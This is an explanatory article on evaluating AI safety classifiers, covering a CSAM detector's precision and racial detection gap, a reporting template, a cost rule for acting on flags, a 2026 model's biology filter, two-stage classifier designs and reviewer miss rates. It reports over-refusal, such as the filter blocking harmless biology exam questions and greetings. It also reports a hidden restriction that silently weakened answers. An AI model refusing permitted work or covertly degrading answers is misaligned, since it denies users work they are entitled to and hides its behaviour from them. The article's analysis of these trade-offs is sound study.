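The main online result, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), is that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

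These two figures describe the same result. If the number of finds stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52 percent, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.9. Neither figure gives the precision itself. The table shows four possibilities for an existing tool that flags 10,000 images.

| Abuse images found by both | Old precision | New precision | Old false alarms | New false alarms |
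|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.19% | 9,990 | 5,190 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.9% | 9,900 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 19% | 9,000 | 4,200 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 96% | 5,000 | 200 |

In every row, the new classifier raises 48 percent fewer flags, and each flag is about twice as likely to be correct. In the first row, reviewers would still look at more than 500 harmless images for each abusive one. In the last row, nearly every flag would be correct. Sensitivity also can't be determined from this result, because both tools could miss many of the same images.

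A relative result is still useful. To obtain it, reviewers only have to label the flagged images, not search through millions of unflagged ones. A platform that already uses the old tool can also estimate how much its review queue would shrink if its traffic were similar.

#### Results from partners

Newsroom America lists together the results reported by three companies that tested the classifier early, although the results measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This figure is the classifier's precision, but only for images that scored above a strict threshold on one platform. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on whether the flags were correct. SafetyKit, a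 moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is its sensitivity for one kind of image.

Reports should also give the counts behind the percentages. If fal's reviewers had confirmed 18 of 25 flags, the 95 percent confidence interval around 72 percent would run from 52 to 86 percent. If they had confirmed 1,800 of 2,500, it would run from 70 to 74 percent.

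#### Differences between groups of children

The most serious finding in the card is a racial gap in detection. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier correctly flagged about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images tagged as Black. If real cases resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

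An overall sensitivity could easily hide this gap. If a tenth of the images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88 percent of the others, the overall sensitivity would still be 85 percent. But measuring each group separately takes more data, and harmful examples are scarce even before the tester divides them by race, age and sex. Measuring a sensitivity of 61 percent to within five points takes about 365 images from that group alone. ROOST adds that the classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not yet tested it on video.

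#### The case for publishing

Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the card because it lets organisations choose thresholds and plan human review, and because rival developers publish nothing comparable. Without data from those rivals, nobody can tell whether the racial gap is larger or smaller in other classifiers. Rodriguez and colleagues also want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and show improvement. Although they do draw attention to the least flattering number in the card, their assessment is not entirely independent. One of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, whose review software supported the classifier at its launch.

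Several of the same people had called for such cards in April in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), which counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. With so few competitors, vendors have little reason to publish error rates, and the first to do so risks criticism while the others stay silent. A common objection is that published weaknesses could help offenders avoid detection, but François and her co-authors reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that safety teams can't add other safeguards if they don't know about them.

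François and colleagues also propose a way round the shortage of test data. A trusted organisation would keep a verified test set on a closed server, and developers would submit their classifiers to it without seeing the images. All the classifiers would then be tested on the same images, with results broken down by type of content and by group. A deployer would still need to know the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, which a central collection of abuse images cannot provide.

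### A reporting template

According to Anthropic, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A vendor can describe a prompt filter's evaluation in about a page. The entries below are for an imaginary filter, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | English requests for sexual, violent or dangerous content, as defined in the attached policy |
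| Threshold | 0.80, chosen on separate data before the test |
| Harmful test prompts | 1,200: 800 from confirmed abuse cases and 400 that testers reworded to avoid detection |
| Sensitivity | 1,080 of 1,200, or 90% (88 to 92%); 93% on the confirmed cases and 84% on the reworded prompts |
| Source of harmless prompts | 50,000 random prompts from one week of traffic to a general chatbot |
| Flags in that traffic | 145, of which 45 were harmful and 100 harmless |
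| False-alarm rate | 100 of about 49,950, or 0.20% (0.16 to 0.24%) |
| Hard benign prompts | 60 of 500 flagged, or 12% (9 to 15%) |
| Class mix | 2.3% harmful when both main test sets are combined |
| Labels | two readers for each flagged or harmful test prompt, and a third if they disagreed; nobody read the unflagged traffic |

The vendor then converts the two error rates into counts per million prompts. The lower end of each precision range uses the unfavourable ends of both intervals, and the upper end uses the favourable ends.

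| Prevalence | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms per million prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 1,998 | 31% (27 to 36%) |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 2,000 | 4.3% (3.5 to 5.3%) |

The template uses sampled traffic to check the calculated precision. In the sample, 45 of 145 flags (31 percent) were correct, which matches the precision calculated for a prevalence of 0.1 percent. A large difference would have meant either that the prevalence that week was not 0.1 percent or that the harmful test prompts were easier or harder to detect than the ones real users send.

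The same filter could be advertised as 99.6 percent accurate, since it made 220 errors on about 51,150 test prompts. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 97.7 percent on the same prompts.

A deployer with unusual users can recalculate these figures for its own mix of prompts. At the clinic described earlier, 20 percent of harmless prompts were hard benign ones, so this filter's false-alarm rate there would be about 2.6 percent. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the clinic should expect about 25,600 false alarms per million prompts instead of 2,000, and a precision of 3.4 percent instead of 31 percent.

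## When an alarm that is usually wrong is still worth acting on

A clinic whose filter has a precision of 3.4 percent gets about 28 false alarms for each correct one. It may still be right to run the filter, depending on what the product does with a flagged prompt and how much worse it is to miss a harmful prompt than to flag a harmless one.

### The cost rule

Suppose a false alarm costs C_fa and a miss costs C_miss, in money or any other common unit, and a prompt has a probability p of being harmful. If the product acts on the prompt, the average cost is (1 − p) × C_fa, because acting is a mistake only when the prompt is harmless. If it lets the prompt pass, the average cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

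p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

and therefore when:

p > C_fa ÷ (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the product should act only on prompts that are more likely to be harmful than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1 in 1,001 chance that the prompt is harmful is enough.

The filter in the running example raises about 53 false alarms for each harmful prompt it catches, so acting on its flags is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 53 times as much harm as a false alarm.

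Both costs depend on the action. C_miss includes only the harm that the action would have prevented. If a product has already refused a request, banning the user prevents only what that user might try next, so failing to ban does less harm than answering the request would have. A mistaken ban also does much more harm than a mistaken refusal. For both reasons, a ban requires a higher probability that the alarm is right than a refusal does. The next table uses invented cost ratios to show how far apart these thresholds can be.

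| Action after a flag | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a weaker model | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send to a human reviewer | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Refuse the request | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| Ban the account | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Report the user to the police | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Under these assumptions, the example filter's precision of 1.9 percent is high enough to justify sending a flagged prompt to a weaker model or a human reviewer, but not refusing it, and certainly not banning the user. A product can use several of these actions if it sets a separate threshold for each.

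The rule also determines where to put a threshold. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the filter should flag a score only if harmful prompts produce that score at least k times as often as harmless ones, where:

k = (harmless prompts ÷ harmful prompts) × (C_fa ÷ C_miss)

If the scores follow the equal-spread normal model, with a distance of d′ between the two averages, this gives:

best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(k) ÷ d′

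The next table applies the formula to the example filter, whose d′ is 3.29, and a million prompts of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability of harm needed | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 325 | 90 | 78% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 597 | 1,200 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 828 | 9,500 | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
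| 10,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 172,000 | 0.57% |

The example's threshold is almost exactly right for a deployer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A stricter threshold would improve precision, but for that deployer the extra misses would outweigh the false alarms avoided.

Precision is higher than the required probability in every row because it is an average over all flagged prompts, and those with high scores are more likely to be harmful than those that barely reach the threshold. A deployer therefore can't conclude from precision above the required probability that a threshold is low enough or high enough. The deployer can instead check a sample of prompts that score just over the threshold. If the proportion that are harmful is below the required probability, the threshold is too low.

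### Is low precision a fair price?

People who defend broad filters usually argue that C_miss is very large. A user who gets a worse answer to a homework question loses a few minutes, but a user who gets help with a biological weapon could kill many people. When the harms differ this much, a filter could raise thousands of false alarms for each correct flag and still be worth running.

The argument needs a limit, because a large enough C_miss would justify flagging every prompt. C_miss should be the harm from the worst outcome multiplied by the chance that it would happen only because of the answer. Most people who ask for something dangerous could not carry it out with any answer, and some could find the same information elsewhere. The benefit of a broad filter is also limited to the harmful prompts that a narrower one would miss. If a narrow filter already catches 95 percent of them, the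 broader filter's additional false alarms have to be weighed against the remaining 5 percent.

Critics of low precision mostly dispute C_fa, which the rule treats as a fixed number. Each false alarm can do more harm as false alarms become more frequent. Someone who gets one a year hardly notices, but someone who gets several a day may move to a competitor, possibly one with weaker safeguards. Reviewers who see too many false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously, as Axelsson argued about security officers, and so miss harmful prompts that the filter flagged.

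Some users, such as clinic staff or people who type Bangla in Latin letters, can also get far more false alarms than others. The average burden per prompt can therefore look small even when a few groups find the product close to unusable.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic made this trade-off openly in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Separate classifiers check requests for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

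Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer considered that enough because well-resourced attackers might use the model for highly risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, they could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. It later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company refined the filter.

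#### What users met

Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. According to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the word "Hello" set off Fable 5's checks. The greeting may not have been the cause, because Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory and files. A disease researcher's notes could therefore set them off.

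One user measured false positives using 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
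| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Overall the filter blocked 43 questions, or 36 percent, but that figure depends on the choice of subjects. The samples are also small, so 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 82 percent, and none out of 45 with a rate as high as 6 percent. The difference between subjects is still far too large to be due to chance. The filter blocked high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, at least as often as virology questions, so it seems to have reacted to the subject rather than to the danger.

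Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This is a flag rate for all the classifiers together, measured per session rather than per prompt. It is compatible with the complaints, because if fewer than 5 percent of sessions involve biology, a filter could flag every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5 percent.

The flag rate limits precision. If 5 percent of sessions triggered a safeguard and one session in a thousand was harmful, at most one flagged session in 50 was harmful. Anthropic would count the false alarms differently, because its filter is meant to catch "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad purposes. Flagging a virologist's honest question about a pathogen is correct by that standard, but it would be a false alarm if "harmful" referred to the user's intent.

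#### How much a false alarm cost

The harm from these false alarms depended on what happened after a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Vals AI, an outside tester that compares models on standard tests. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, so the false alarms did little damage to the score. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.6 percent, almost 38 points lower.

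Many developers were in the second position. When companies build Claude into their own software through its API, a flag produces a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. In the 120-question test, a block appeared as an error message, and a single error like this can halt a longer automated job.

A flag does even more harm if the user doesn't know about it. Fortune (2026) reported a separate restriction at launch, under which Fable 5 would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Users who aren't told can't rephrase the request or report a mistake, so the company hears less about its false alarms. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction within days with a visible switch to the weaker model.

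There is little evidence that the filters drove customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, isn't limited to biology, and includes no numbers.

#### The August update

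In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what to block, described harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an observer joking after the change that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

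The 85 percent sets a rough upper limit on the original filter's precision. If the new classifier catches all the dual-use and harmful requests that the old one caught, and the traffic was similar, at most 15 of every 100 fallbacks at launch involved content that Anthropic wanted to block. The share that came from people with bad intentions must have been far smaller.

Whether the update was an improvement overall depends on how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Consider 1,000 fallbacks under the old filter, of which the new one removes 850. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a fallback, a single harmful request among those 850 would outweigh all the false alarms avoided. For a biological weapon, the ratio could be much higher. Nobody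 outside the company can do this calculation without knowing how many harmful requests get through.

The case for the launch filter is still fairly strong. Compared with a delay, biology users of Anthropic's apps lost little, since they got answers from a model they already had, and everyone else got the new model sooner. But the August update also supports the critics. Several weeks of work removed most of the fallbacks, so the low precision resulted largely from the rush to release and wasn't necessary for safety.

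Anthropic has since changed the consequences of a flag as well as the filter. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it charges customers for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. This raises the cost of a false alarm, and Anthropic charges only for blocks by the classifiers with the lowest false-positive rates, which by September included biology. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage.

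Anthropic also treats vetted users differently. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable keeps strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply through a verification programme for access to Mythos, the same underlying model. Vetting lowers the probability of harm before any flag. If vetted users were a hundred times less likely than the general public to send a harmful prompt, a flag that meant a 2 percent chance of harm from the public would mean about 0.02 percent from them. Under the cost rule, that difference could justify rerouting the public's request and answering the vetted user's.

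### Adding a second check

A deployer can avoid choosing between many misses and many false alarms by running a second filter on the prompts that the first one flags, and acting only if both agree. Suppose the example filter is the first stage, and the second has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. If their errors are independent, the second filter also flags about 902 of the 950 harmful prompts and 999 of the 49,950 false alarms. Precision rises from 1.9 to about 47 percent, while sensitivity falls from 95 to 90 percent.

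A flag from the first stage multiplies the odds of harm by its likelihood ratio of 19, and a flag from the second multiplies them by 47.5. Together, the two flags turn odds of 1 to 999 into roughly 902 to 999.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a hard benign prompt can trigger both filters for the same reason. If the second stage repeats 30 percent of the first stage's false alarms, 14,985 of them remain, fifteen times as many as with independent errors, and precision is only about 6 percent.

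Testing the second filter on a random sample of harmless prompts would not reveal the problem. Thirty percent of the first stage's false alarms are only 1.5 percent of all harmless prompts, so the second filter could flag all of those and still have an overall false-alarm rate of exactly 2 percent. A test that would reveal the problem is to collect harmless prompts that the first stage has flagged and count how many the second stage also flags.

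Shared errors on harmful prompts have the opposite effect. If the second filter misses mainly the harmful prompts that the first already missed, it loses few of the 950 that reach it, and the combined sensitivity stays closer to 95 percent than to 90. Two filters therefore work best together when they miss the same harmful prompts but wrongly flag different harmless ones.

#### Constitutional Classifiers++

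Anthropic uses this arrangement in the successor to its first Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions, all of which classify the user's prompt together with the model's reply. In an earlier two-stage version, a small classifier checked all traffic and escalated about 10 percent of it to a classifier that required roughly three times as much computation. Escalating an exchange only took some extra computing time, so the first stage could have a false-alarm rate that would be intolerable if each flag led to a refusal.

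In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent, so only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

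The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first system, which is more than seven times as high. But its comparison of the systems lists 0.073 percent for the previous generation, which would make the reduction only about a third. It also lists 0.036 percent for the earlier two-stage version, slightly lower than the final system's rate. The larger gain is in computation, which fell about eightfold from the earlier two-stage version to the final system.

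A system can have low precision even if it flags only 0.05 percent of exchanges, or 500 per million. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, 20 percent of its flags would be correct. If only 10 were harmful, at most 2 percent would be correct.

The final score combines the probe's score with the second classifier's instead of using the second classifier's alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, probably because the probe uses the protected model's internal state. They measured this on exchanges that testers had designed to elicit harmful information. The result is good evidence that each can catch harmful exchanges the other misses, but it doesn't show whether both wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry questions. The probe on its own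 flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Human reviewers and rare targets

The second check can also be a person. At one minute per flagged prompt, the three filters described above would need these amounts of review for every million prompts:

| Filter | Flags | Harmful prompts among them | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 50,900 | 950 | 848 hours |
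| Two stages, independent errors | 1,901 | 902 | 32 hours |
| Two stages, 30% of false alarms repeated | 15,887 | 902 | 265 hours |

A product with 4 billion prompts a week would need about 85,000 full-time reviewers for the first stage alone. Review is also too slow to replace blocking in most chat products, where users expect an answer within seconds. It suits decisions that can wait, such as bans, which require a much higher probability of harm than an automatic flag usually provides.

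Reviewers also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards. Trained staff show it too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

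Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, raising their decision threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by d′, showed no reliable change. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies found larger effects, a common sign that striking results were more likely to be published.

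Moving the threshold in this way can be rational. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the best threshold also becomes stricter as harmful prompts become rarer. But an experienced reviewer may learn how rare the targets are without giving enough weight to the harm of missing one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and instead attribute most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

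The prevalence a reviewer faces is the share of harmful prompts in the queue, which is the filter's precision. If Wolfe's figures applied here, reviewers would miss about 30 percent of the harmful prompts in the first stage's queue, where 1.9 percent of prompts are harmful, and find 665. In the queue from two independent stages, where nearly half are harmful, they would miss about 7 percent and find 839. The second stage discards 48 harmful prompts, but reviewers could find 174 more with it than without it.

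That calculation is only an illustration, because reading a flagged prompt differs from searching a cluttered image. The effect can even reverse when people sort items one at a time and never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people without feedback broadened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who has seen no real threats all day might start to count borderline prompts as threats. In similar experiments with feedback after every decision, people became more reluctant to report a target. Moderators seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how often they miss threats.

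The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. A deployer could similarly add known harmful prompts to the review queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The share of added prompts they catch would also be a direct estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity, as long as those prompts are about as hard to recognise as real ones.
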